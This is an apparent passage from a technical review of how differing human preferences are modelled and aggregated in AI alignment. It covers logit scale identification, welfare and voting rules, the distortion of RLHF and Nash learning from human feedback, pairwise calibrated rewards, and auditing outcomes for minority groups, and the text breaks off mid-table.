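| One graded comparison | As above, plus a shared threshold and control over the size of differences | The whole distribution, for almost every threshold |
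| One choice among three or more | Weighted sum, logit noise, scores that vary freely around zero, few extreme weights, questions independent of weights | The whole distribution, including lengths |
| One comparison, all pairs of five or more options | Exactly two groups with logit noise | Both groups' utility differences and sizes, with rare exceptions |

### Strong feelings or consistent choices?

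When a model recovers the length of someone's weights, it is not clear what that length means. Someone with weights of (2, 4) makes the same trade-off as a majority member with weights of (1, 2), but chooses more consistently. That person may care twice as much about both attributes, or may care equally and choose with half the noise. We can write a person's utility as

$$U=\alpha\cdot x+\frac{1}{s}\,\varepsilon$$

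where α is how much the person cares about each attribute in x, ε is standard noise, and s is larger for people who choose more consistently. Multiplying everything by s changes no choice and gives weights of sα. A logit fit estimates this product. Asking the same question again measures the person's consistency more precisely, but both explanations predict the same consistency.

The noise includes everything the model leaves out. Someone who cares a lot about the length of a reply will seem erratic in a model that scores only candour and reassurance, even if they never hesitate.

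Many researchers have tried to separate the two sources statistically by giving each person a random scale factor as well as random weights. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this cannot work, because a mixed logit with correlated weights already allows for people whose weights are all large or all small. An extra random factor only changes the shape of the distribution, so any improvement in fit may come from that change.

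They demonstrate this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between routes that differed in time and cost. The table gives the log-likelihood of several models, where a higher (less negative) number means a better fit:

| Distribution of weights | No separate scale factor | Lognormal scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
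| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

The scale factor, which lets some people choose more consistently than others, improves the fit by 307 units with normal weights but by almost nothing with correlated lognormal weights. The large gain may therefore reflect the shape of the weight distribution rather than differences in consistency. The product of two lognormal variables is lognormal, so the scale factor adds no new distribution shape when the weights are already lognormal, and Hess and Rose attribute the small remaining gain to simulation error.

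The models that fit at −9,326.5 and −9,326.7 have the same number of parameters, so the choices give no reason to prefer either one. Yet they describe people very differently. In one, travellers vary greatly in consistency, and their underlying weights on time and cost are unrelated. In the other, those weights are correlated and there is no scale factor.

Hess and Train make the same point with people choosing household appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which makes the two weights positively correlated. Others dislike borrowing and want rebates instead, which pushes the correlation down. Differences in how consistently people choose add a further positive correlation. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all these effects, and the data alone cannot separate them. Any separation a model produces depends on the shapes assumed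 for its distributions.

Choices can show that people differ in more than scale, which is how consistently they choose. If they differed only in scale, everyone's weights would be in the same proportion. In the draft example they are not, so some of the difference must lie in what people value. But no pattern of choices can show that scale is constant.

This is a serious problem for ranking answers by average utility. The minority's weights are 84% longer than the majority's. If the extra length reflects stronger feelings, A has the higher average utility. If it reflects only more consistent choices, we should compare weights of equal length, and B has the higher average.

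Hess and Rose suggest using other evidence, such as measured features of the person or the survey, or additional questions that bear on scale. They also mention models in which utility is not linear in the weights, though researchers rarely use them. If all of someone's weights shrink by a third near the end of a long survey, fatigue is a more likely cause than a sudden loss of interest in both candour and reassurance. Comparisons between people are riskier. If experienced writers have larger weights, they may be more decisive, or they may have more at stake.

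### What ratios of weights can rescue

The scale multiplies both weights, so dividing one by the other removes it. A unit of candour is worth 0.5 units of reassurance to the majority and 4 to the minority, whatever explains the difference in length. If everybody wants more reassurance, these ratios are enough to determine how each person ranks any set of answers and what share of people prefer A to B. Economists usually divide by the weight on price, which turns the other weights into *willingness to pay*.

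Ratios do not make different people's utilities comparable. Suppose we average the value of candour in units of reassurance:

$$0.7\times 0.5+0.3\times 4=1.55$$

On this measure a unit of candour is worth more than a unit of reassurance, so A beats B. Now average the value of reassurance in units of candour:

$$0.7\times 2+0.3\times 0.25=1.475$$

This time reassurance is worth more, and B beats A, although nobody's preferences have changed. Whether we measure in reassurance or candour, we treat one unit of it as equally valuable to everyone. Choosing the unit therefore means deciding how to compare people, and we can't settle that from their choices alone.

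Ratios are also unreliable when the weight in the denominator can be close to zero. Hess and Train point out that if the weight on price follows a normal distribution, average willingness to pay is undefined. Reassurance would be an equally poor unit, because some writers may not want it at all. Ignoring correlations between weights can also make people's trade-offs look more or less varied than they are. It is often safer to estimate the full distribution and report the share of people on each side of a particular trade-off than to report an average ratio.

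### Knowing the population without knowing the person

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data, and some quantities that are identifiable in principle need impractically large samples to estimate. Distinguishing the divided population from the uniform one is easy, because 32.3% and 22.5% are about two standard errors apart with 100 people. Estimating finer details of the distribution takes far more data.

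Ge and colleagues calculate how many people are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. For average weights, the number grows in proportion to the number of attributes, and halving the error takes four times as many people. Estimating the averages of products of three weights, which describe how lopsided the distribution is, takes far more people. With ten attributes and three answers per person, the main factor in the guarantee is 10², or 100. With two answers per person, it is 11¹¹, or about 285 billion. The guarantees are upper limits, and a good method might need far fewer people. Still, these figures favour collecting more than two answers per person, even though two are provably enough. The proof is a stronger argument for recording who gave each answer, as PRISM and Community Alignment do and Anthropic's HH data do not.

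Even perfect knowledge of the population leaves one person's weights uncertain. Suppose a system has an exact model of the two groups in the draft example and records a new user choosing twice between A and B. Its best rule is to assign the user to the minority after two As and to the majority otherwise. This rule misclassifies 7% of the majority and 9% of the minority. Surveying more people would not reduce these errors, because the system's model of the groups is already exact.

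Two answers reveal even less about an individual when there are more attributes. If people choose without noise, each answer shows only which half of all possible directions a person's weights lie in, and answers to two questions at right angles narrow this to a quarter. But two answers each from enough people can show how these directions are distributed across the whole population.

Chidambaram and colleagues note that we can determine one person's weights from that person's choices alone only if the questions differ in at least as many independent directions as there are attributes. We also need to know the person's probability of choosing each option, which we can't learn from a single answer. A few dozen answers might be enough for two attributes, but nobody could answer enough questions for a reward model with thousands of internal features, so any estimate for an individual depends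 heavily on shrinkage towards the population.

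## Combining different weights into one decision

Even a perfect model of how people weigh candour and reassurance leaves open which answer the system should send. An *aggregation rule* settles that by turning many people's weights or choices into one decision or policy. For comments on drafts, though, the system may not need a single decision. Here are four ways it could use the example's weights:

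| | Majority's average utility | Minority's | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send A to everyone | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.90 |
| Send A 30% of the time and B 70%, at random | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.76 |
| Guess each person's group from two earlier choices | 1.93 | 3.72 | 2.47 |
| Show A and B and let each person take their favourite | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.60 |

Letting people choose from a short list works best. Ge and colleagues call the average utility of each person's favourite on the list *top-choice welfare*, and a developer can pick the list that maximises it. Guessing each person's group comes close, even though it misplaces 7% of the majority and 9% of the minority. Random sampling serves the distributional aim but does worse here than sending everyone A, because writers often get the other group's favourite.

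Personal answers have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. For example, a writer who always gets the warm reply may never learn that the draft has a fatal flaw.

Some decisions also can't be split. An online community needs one set of moderation rules, and a hospital can give a kidney to only one patient. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, add two reasons for a single policy: the user's type may be unknown, and a widely accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste.

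### One population, three winners

If one answer has to serve everybody, each of the three can win:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | A |
| Majority vote (share ranking it first) | 30% | 70% | 0% | B |
| Maximin (utility of the worst-off group) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | C |
| Nash welfare | 1.52 | 1.62 | 1.75 | C |
| Average utility, each person's weights rescaled to sum to one | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | B |

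*Maximin* picks the answer whose worst-off group does best. *Nash welfare* multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. With groups of 70% and 30%, the score for C is

$$1.5^{0.7}\times 2.5^{0.3}=1.75$$

A product punishes low utilities more than a sum does, so it favours answers that leave nobody far behind.

A language model samples its answers, so a rule can also choose a mixture of them. Sending A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time gives each group an expected utility of 1.75, which is more than the 1.5 that C guarantees. The mixture that maximizes Nash welfare is about 37% A and 63% B. These expected utilities are averages, so they best describe what people get if they use the system often. Someone who sends in a single draft gets either A or B, and may get the one they like less.

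### Comparing one person's utility with another's

In the last row of the table, rescaling changes the majority's weights to (1/3, 2/3) and the minority's to (0.8, 0.2). Everyone still ranks the three answers the same way, but the winner changes from A to B. Under the original weights, people with larger weights have more influence, though we can't tell from their choices whether they feel more strongly or only choose more consistently. Rescaling gives everyone the same total influence, however strongly they feel. Choosing between the two is a moral decision about how much each person's gains should count.

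A developer who wants to treat people equally must still choose how to scale their weights, and that choice can change the decision. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's weight vector to length one before averaging, and notes that a developer could make the weights sum to one instead. Suppose 20% of people have weights (1, 0) on candour and reassurance, and 80% have (0.4, 0.6). These weights already sum to one, and their average is (0.52, 0.48), which favours A, the more candid option. Scaled to length one, the second set becomes (0.55, 0.83) and the average becomes (0.64, 0.67), which favours B, the more reassuring option. The result changes because scaling to length one gives more total weight to people with balanced priorities.

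*Relative utilitarianism* sets each person's worst available answer to 0 and their best to 1, then averages across people. With A, B and C available, B averages 0.7 and A 0.3. An insulting reply that names no faults and scores −1 on reassurance would be everybody's last choice, worth −2 to the majority and −1 to the minority. Adding it widens the majority's range from 1 point to 4 but the minority's only from 3 to 5, so the rescaled gap between A and B shrinks more for the majority. A then averages 0.825 and B 0.820, so adding the reply changes the winner from B to A.

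In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) argue that a planner can justify treating utilities as measured on one scale only if some change to the outcome, such as adding a unit of a particular good, raises everyone's utility by the same amount wherever they start. A planner who accepts comparisons based on such a unit, and otherwise follows the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, has to add utilities up.

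In the draft example, either a unit of reassurance or a unit of candour can play this role. As the previous section showed, A wins if we measure everyone's utility in reassurance, and B wins if we measure it in candour. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units qualify, choosing one requires further economic or moral argument. They also show that, for choices under risk, average utility, relative utilitarianism and Nash welfare all amount to adding up utilities in different common units. When preferences are varied enough, the only other options are simple combinations of these three. This rules out many methods, but the three can still lead to different decisions.

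### Averages, minimums and products

*The Sign Estimator* defends average utility with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both judge gambles by expected utility, that society's preferences treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities.

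The last assumption makes society's value for a prospect depend only on the list of people's utilities. A coin toss between two answers gives each person the average of their utilities for the two answers, and it must likewise give society the average of its values for them. A function that preserves averages is linear, and symmetry gives everyone the same coefficient.

Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, whereas the logit model infers utilities from how consistently people choose between certain outcomes. Someone with the example's utilities should be indifferent between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B, but comparisons between certain outcomes can't test that. The symmetry assumption is also meaningless without a common unit.

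Average utility also doesn't reflect how utility is spread across people. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first. Ge and colleagues consider a milder correction, which subtracts α times the standard deviation of people's utilities from the average. In the draft example, the standard deviation is 1.37 for A and 0.46 for C, so any α above about 0.11 changes the choice from A to C.

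This correction has the odd side effect that an option's score can fall when one group comes to value it more. With α = 1, A scores 0.53. If the minority valued A at 6 instead of 4, and the majority's utility stayed the same, the score would fall to 0.21 even though nobody would be worse off.

Maximin avoids that problem and protects people whom averaging would leave badly off, which is why MaxMin-RLHF uses it. But it does not account for group size. If the minority were one person in a thousand, maximin would still choose C, although B would be worth about half a unit more to the average person. The result also depends on how the analyst divides people into classes, since any new class could be the worst-off.

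Doubling someone's utilities doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks the answers, because it multiplies every answer's score by the same factor. But the ranking does depend on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every utility changes no one's choice, yet it makes A the Nash winner, because the same gaps are now small in proportion to the totals. Nash welfare is also undefined for the insulting reply, which has negative utility for everyone. A developer could set zero at the value of getting no reply, but would then need data on how people compare each answer with no reply.

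People's choices determine each user type's utilities only up to an added constant. Suppose a rule scores each answer from its utilities to the different types, and ranks the answers the same way whichever constants we pick. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, such a rule must be a weighted sum of the types' utilities. This also excludes maximin, which switches from C to B when we add 3 to the minority's utilities, because the majority is then the worse-off group for every answer. Weighting each person equally gives the ordinary average.

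The proof takes the scale of utility from the noise in people's choices. If we doubt that this noise measures strength of feeling, we should want a rule that gives the same ranking when we rescale one group's utilities, but rescaling can change a ranking by average utility. The theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer averages to maximin only for someone who already trusts that scale.

Training a model directly on this average is hard. Shirali and colleagues show that a method like DPO, which trains without a reward model, can reliably find the best policy only by discarding the pairs of answers on which different types of users disagree. This is true even if every type labels every pair. To use all the data, a developer has to fit a reward model for each type and then average the rewards.

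### Votes

Voting does not require a common unit or zero point for utility, because a ballot records only the order of a person's preferences. This is its main advantage when people cannot agree on how to compare utilities. The drawback, as with the pooled fit, is that a mild preference counts about as much as a very strong one.

Voting also leaves the choice of voting rule open. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman's proposed pipeline, uses personal reward models as a jury. A language model writes a varied set of replies to a question, each reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one to show the user. Jurors with weights of (1, 2) and (10, 20) submit identical ballots because their weights have the same ratio.

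Freedman tested four voting rules on juries of simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with hand-chosen weights on six moral concerns, including care, equality and purity. The rules were Borda's rule; plurality, which counts first choices; instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly drops the reply with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes; and Copeland's rule, which counts how many other replies a reply beats head to head. Each jury had 30 members, and Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times.

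When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules picked the same reply in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On the other two, gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant-runoff voting favoured one reply while Borda and Copeland favoured another. So the choice of rule mattered more when the jurors disagreed more, although three questions and invented voters are weak evidence for a general claim.

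Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because near-copies of a reply don't split its support. The pipeline also replaces jurors as values change. If the population's values move by at most δ per period and the jury is drawn from the last ω periods, the lag adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury and the current population. A larger jury drawn from a longer window represents that window better but is more out of date.

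Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as people's noisy choices among A, B and C do. Any rule for choosing a single winner then has to go against one of the majorities.

### Averaging weights or averaging choices

With weighted sums, averaging people's weights gives the same ranking as averaging their utilities, but averaging their choices can give a different one. In the draft example, a person with the average weights, (1.9, 1.7), would choose A over B 55% of the time, but the actual people choose A only 47.4% of the time. A developer would therefore get A by averaging the weights and then predicting a choice, but B by predicting each person's choice and then counting.

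Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) took the first route in an early system, described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine to fit a separate set of weights for each visitor, on 23 features such as the number of people saved and whether they were crossing legally. They then averaged these sets into one, partly for speed, since a car with failed brakes has no time to run a million models.

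To see how often the shortcut changed the decision, they compared it with a slower method, which applies the Borda rule to the rankings that the individual models predict. The two methods picked the same outcome in 98.2% of 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, and in 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging weights and averaging choices agree on every pair of options if people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, for the same reason that the sign estimator works. The high agreement suggests that a small group with strong feelings rarely opposed a large group with mild ones in these dilemmas. However, they assumed that the fitted weights were correct, even though each visitor had given only about 14 answers.

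Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, once the system has its single average model, nearly every familiar voting rule selects the option with the highest average utility. The "voters" in this theorem are repeated noisy draws from one average person, so averaging has removed the real disagreements before the vote. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the choice of voting rule is unimportant when people disagree.

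Averaging also requires deciding who the voters are. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one set of weights to each of 137 countries in the Moral Machine data and treats the countries as voters. A small country then counts as much as a large one, and people who disagree with most people in their country have no vote of their own.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

A developer who accepts average utility as the goal, but has only anonymous choices, can still ask how far short a method might fall. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method delivers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for RLHF and for an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the logit formula,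 with utility differences multiplied by β, so a larger β means more consistent choices. If we divide the draft example's utilities by 4 to fit this range, β is 4.

Some loss is unavoidable. When each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

in some population. For β = 4 this is 2.07, so no method can guarantee even half of the achievable average utility. The bound rises with β because people who choose very consistently reveal little about how much they care.

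Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to Nash welfare, trains a model to win a game rather than to maximize a single reward. Two models each write an answer, and a random person picks the answer they prefer. The goal is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. In practice, developers approximate this by training the model against versions of itself. If a majority prefers one answer to every other, the best strategy is always to give that answer. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the best strategy is to choose randomly among the three.

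In the draft example, the mixture is 58% C, 21% A and 21% B. C gets the largest share because the majority for B over A, the two extremes, is the largest of the three majorities. The mixture has an average utility of 1.8. B, which the pooled reward ranks first, has an average of 1.7, and A has 1.9. Dividing A's 1.9 by the other two averages gives a loss factor of 1.06 for the game and 1.12 for the pooled reward.

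The worst cases are much further apart:

| | No limit on how far training moves the model | Training must keep the model close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |

These rates hold for large β. RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues derive their upper bounds by bounding the logistic curve between two straight lines. If the curve were itself a straight line, nothing would be lost, so the loss depends on how much it bends.

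This is a strong argument for the game over the pooled reward, but the analysis covers only one prompt at a time and assumes that training finds the best possible policy. Using distortion as the measure also assumes that utilities between 0 and 1 mean the same thing for everyone. It further assumes that average utility is the right target, so a developer who favours maximin has no particular reason to want low distortion.

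### Several reward functions instead of one

Another approach keeps the disagreement instead of resolving it, much as proportional representation gives a parliament several parties. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward functions, each with a share of the total weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the reward functions that prefer the first answer have a combined weight equal to the fraction of people who prefer it. If r_j is a reward function and α_j its weight, the requirement is

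$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(y_1)>r_j(y_2)] = \text{share of people who prefer } y_1 \text{ to } y_2$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false. In the draft example, one reward function with the majority's ranking and a weight of 0.7, plus one with the minority's ranking and a weight of 0.3, would do it.

A few reward functions can represent a large population for the same reason that a small opinion poll can describe a country. If we drew k people at random and used their true rewards, the expected squared error in any share would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 people. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues build a set one model at a time. They train a reward model on the shares, measure the remaining error, train the next model on that error, and readjust the weights.

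They tested this on four datasets in which several people (or, in one dataset, several scoring models) had judged each pair. Two to four reward models already matched the shares better than any single reward could, and the gains tapered off at around six. The comparison slightly favours the method because it treats a single reward as predicting that everyone will choose the higher-scored answer. A pooled logit model predicts percentages, and it predicts the 47.4% for A against B exactly. But a language model trained hard on one reward would favour the same answers every time, whereas training on several rewards produces several models that tend to favour different answers.

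A developer can show or merge answers from all of those models, pick the model that suits the user, or sample the models in proportion to their weights. These uses correspond to the three aims that Sorensen and colleagues distinguish.

The method needs no record of who made each choice, which makes it easier to apply but creates two problems. The first is that it treats noise in people's choices as disagreement. Only 30% of people in the example value A above B, but 47.4% choose A when asked once. A set calibrated to those choices would give nearly half of its weight to rewards that favour A. It would represent how people choose on a given occasion, including their lapses. Linking each person's answers could separate lapses from disagreement, but this method doesn't do that.

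The second problem is that a set may include a reward function that endorses behaviour most people would strongly reject. To exclude such functions, Halpern and colleagues measure how often each one disagrees with a random person. They prove that removing functions whose disagreement rate is far above the lowest possible rate does limited damage to calibration. On answers A, B and C, the majority's reward disagrees with a random person 30% of the time and the minority's 70%. If the cut-off is twice the lowest rate, the minority's reward counts as an outlier. A minority disagrees with others often by definition, so a developer would need another test to tell a dangerous view from an unusual one.

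Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee that the right share of reward functions will score a given answer highest among many. Guaranteeing this would require people to rank several answers or pick the best of them. For highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than trying to mirror the population.

### What people prefer and what is right

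All these rules start from what people want. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that facts about preferences alone can't show how a machine ought to behave. The fact that few people are honest doesn't imply that dishonesty is right, just as the fact that 70% of people prefer B doesn't imply that the system should send B. They also reject adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed preferences, because people have often preferred terrible things, including slavery.

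Kim and colleagues apply this to the Moral Machine and to the system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from it. If a culture places less value on an ethnic minority, fitting weights to that culture's choices would build the bias into its cars. The Moral Machine didn't include ethnicity, so its data can't show this bias. But leaving ethnicity out was itself an ethical decision that didn't come from a survey. Kim and colleagues also point out that "utility" in a choice model measures only what someone prefers, whatever the motive, while for a utilitarian philosopher it means something good in itself, such as happiness.

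One reply is that the weights matter because they give people a say. A developer has to choose some trade-off between candour and reassurance, but may have no right to impose a private view on millions of users. This argument relies on the moral premise that people should have a voice in decisions that affect them, so it doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone. It can hold even when people choose badly. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly treats alignment as a matter of governance: who sets the objectives, whose interests count, and how affected communities can contest the result.

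A large dataset is not enough to satisfy that premise. The Moral Machine was built to study how people judge dilemmas, so its visitors were answering a survey, but the later system counted their answers as votes. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a more convincing case, a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who knew the problem. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. Even this project would meet LaCroix's conditions only if people had some way to challenge the outcome.

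A different reply is to treat other people's judgements as evidence. If we are unsure how much candour matters morally, the views of many thoughtful people may be a better guide than our own, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If 101 people each had an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if each had a 40% chance, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time. Combining judgements reduces scattered errors but amplifies shared prejudices. This approach also fits only questions that have a right answer, and how warm a reply should be may not be one of them.

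A developer can also limit which preferences count, for instance by ignoring any weight people place on ethnicity, or by setting a minimum standard of honesty that can't be traded for more reassurance. Kim and colleagues would ask where these limits come from, since they can't come from the data, and why principles good enough to set the limits shouldn't also decide the rest. They propose starting from principles, such as respect for autonomy, and using facts about people to work out what those principles require in a given case.

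On that approach, measured weights matter much more in some decisions than in others. In feedback on a draft, respecting the writer's autonomy mostly means giving the comments the writer wants, so a good estimate of the writer's weights answers much of the moral question. When the decision is whom a self-driving car should hit, the people at risk have claims that don't depend on how strangers weigh their age or sex.

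## Testing whether minorities have been averaged away

A system can follow a defensible aggregation rule and still fail a small group, because the group may have disappeared from the data or the model before anyone applied the rule. To check for this, a developer has to recruit members of that group and test the finished system with them.

### Recruiting small groups

A random panel of 50 people has a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of including nobody from a group that makes up 3% of the population. With 99 people the chance falls below 5%, but one member is too few to represent the group. A panel of 1,000 would include only about 30 people from the group, and a percentage estimated from 30 people has a margin of error of up to 18 points.

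The usual remedy is *oversampling*, which means recruiting more of a group than its share of the population. Suppose the minority in the draft example is 3% of the population, and a developer recruits 300 people from the majority and 100 from the minority. In this panel 44% of people choose answer A over B, compared with 29% in the population. To correct for this, the developer weights each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Each majority member then counts as 1.29 people (0.97 ÷ 0.75) and each minority member as 0.12 (0.03 ÷ 0.25). Without this reweighting, a latent class model would estimate the minority at 25% of the population.

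Reweighting makes population figures less precise, so the 400 people give only about as much precision as 318 recruited at random. But figures for the minority are based on 100 people instead of 12.

Oversampling is harder when nobody knows who belongs to the group, and there is no list of people who value candour four times as much as reassurance. A developer could ask many people to choose between A and B three times and invite only those who choose A every time. About 4.5% would pass, and 58% of those would belong to the minority. To find 100 minority members, the developer would have to screen about 3,900 people, and about 70 members of the majority would also pass. The test itself would then need new questions, because those 70 people appear to favour candour only on the screening questions.

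### What an average can hide

Suppose a system predicts which of two answers people will choose. It is correct 90% of the time for a group that makes up 90% of the population, but only 40% of the time, worse than chance, for the remaining 10%. Its accuracy is still 85% when averaged over people (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%), but 65% when averaged over the two groups. A second system that was correct 84% of the time for both groups would score slightly lower on the first average and much higher on the second.

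Population totals can hide even more error. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. The model's prediction for the whole population, 50%, is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

An average over groups depends on the choice of groups. Splitting the larger group in half would raise the average from 65% to 73% without changing any prediction. The *worst-group result*, here 40%, avoids this dilution, but chance affects it more. If 20 groups of 50 people all had a true accuracy of 85%, the lowest observed accuracy would typically be about 75%.

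The worst-group result can also point to the wrong group. In the draft example, no system can predict more than 73% of the majority's choices between A and B, because the rest are noise. For the minority, the limit is 95%. If a system reaches 73% for the majority and 80% for the minority, the majority has the worse result, but only the minority's can improve. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make a similar objection to training methods that reduce only the largest group loss, because a group with a smaller loss can still be far from its own best result. It therefore helps to compare each group's result with the best one possible for that group.

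Testing *calibration within groups* means comparing predicted probabilities with how often members make each choice. This detects a model that is overconfident about a minority, but not one that ignores differences inside a group. In the earlier figures, half of all experienced writers belong to the minority, and experienced writers as a whole choose A over B 61% of the time. A model that predicts 61% for every experienced writer is therefore perfectly calibrated for that group, even though the true chance is 27% for half of them and 95% for the other half. The log-likelihood of new choices would reveal the problem, because a model that distinguished the two kinds of writer would score higher.

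All these figures need uncertainty intervals. An accuracy of 40%, based on one choice from each of 20 people, has a 95% interval from about 22% to 61%. Asking the same people for 20 choices each gives 400 choices, and the margin would be about 5 points if those choices were independent. But choices by one person resemble each other, and with a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the margin is about 10 points. Resampling people instead of individual choices accounts for this. Even a correct interval covers only random sampling error, and leaves out bias from people who declined to take part, misleading labels, and questions that meant different things to different groups.

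### Minorities by label and minorities by weights

Most audits compare demographic groups, as Imai and colleagues did for MixDPO, because the labels are easy to collect. But a minority can also consist of people with unusual weights, whatever their demographics, and an audit by label can miss them. In the draft example, the minority includes 50% of experienced writers and 10% of everyone else. The table shows how many people get the answer they prefer, A or B, under two policies:

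| | B for everyone | A for experienced writers, B for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced writers | 50% | 50% |
| Other writers | 90% | 90% |
| Minority, weights (4, 1) | 0% | 83% |
| Majority, weights (1, 2) | 100% | 64% |

The two policies look identical when compared by label, although the second gives every experienced writer a different answer. The second policy also leaves out the inexperienced writers who want frankness, who make up a sixth of the minority and whose views don't match their label.

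How well demographic labels represent people depends on how well they predict those people's values. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and priorities, from 11 features: country, gender, age, marital status, parenthood, income, occupation, kind of work, education, religion and language. Even with all 11 features, their best model was right only 48.6% of the time on combinations of features absent from the training data, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o without special training (48.5%).

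That figure may overstate how well the labels predict answers. Before training and testing, Zhu and colleagues removed answers on which people with identical profiles disagreed. They could check this only for the 32.8% of samples that shared a profile with another, so much of the remaining disagreement went undetected. Accuracy was also lowest on the questions where answers varied most (a correlation of −0.857), which are also where a minority has most to lose. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles describe social roles rather than individuals.

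Demographic labels seem to add little when there is direct evidence about a person's values. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), language models predicted survey answers in 12 countries from written descriptions of each person's values. Removing the person's demographic details lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. When models guessed demographic details from the descriptions, their accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in Britain. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that short descriptions of people's values carried more information about their ratings than demographics did. Clusters built from those descriptions also explained more of the variation than the most predictive demographic groups.

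Adding more demographic labels may not help either. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) gave five open language models demographic attributes of the people who had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity and politeness, trying every combination of attributes. The models' agreement with the human ratings generally peaked with one to three attributes and fell when the prompt listed them all. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no demographic information.

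Labels can also encourage stereotyping. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the profiles of 1,000 survey respondents and had the models answer 55 questions for each respondent. In five models, the profile raised the average correlation with the person's real answers by 0.03 to 0.27. But for 55% to 83% of people, those models' answers were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. Another randomly chosen member of the group would be closer than the person only about 50% of the time.

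Some of this is unavoidable, because if a system knows only someone's labels, its most accurate guess is close to the group's typical answer, for the same reason that shrinkage improves estimates on average. The harm comes from treating that guess as knowledge of the person. Five of the seven models even placed groups further apart than the real respondents were.

Replacing the profile with a conversation moved all seven models' answers away from the group's centre, but this doesn't prove the models represented people more accurately. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the share of people whose simulated answers moved towards the centre fell from 81% to 32%. But the correlation between its answers and people's real answers fell too, from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.57, slightly below the 0.58 it reached without any information about them. A language model had written the conversations from the same demographic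 profiles, so they may have contained little real information about the individuals.

An audit should therefore use both demographic groups and groups defined by how people weigh concepts. Demographic groups matter in their own right because people may have a claim to equal treatment as members of them. To test groups defined by weights, a developer can estimate people's weights from half of their answers and judge the system on the other half. If the same answers were used for both, chance matches would make the system appear to serve people better than it does.

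### Three studies of who loses

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of predicting preferences on three datasets. One dataset has eight simulated users, each played by a different reward model. The researchers count a user as a minority if the majority's vote matches that user's choices less than half the time. One user qualified, with a match of 33%. The table gives the accuracy of four methods:

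| | Average of the eight users | Minority user | Worst-served user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 72% | 35% | 35% |
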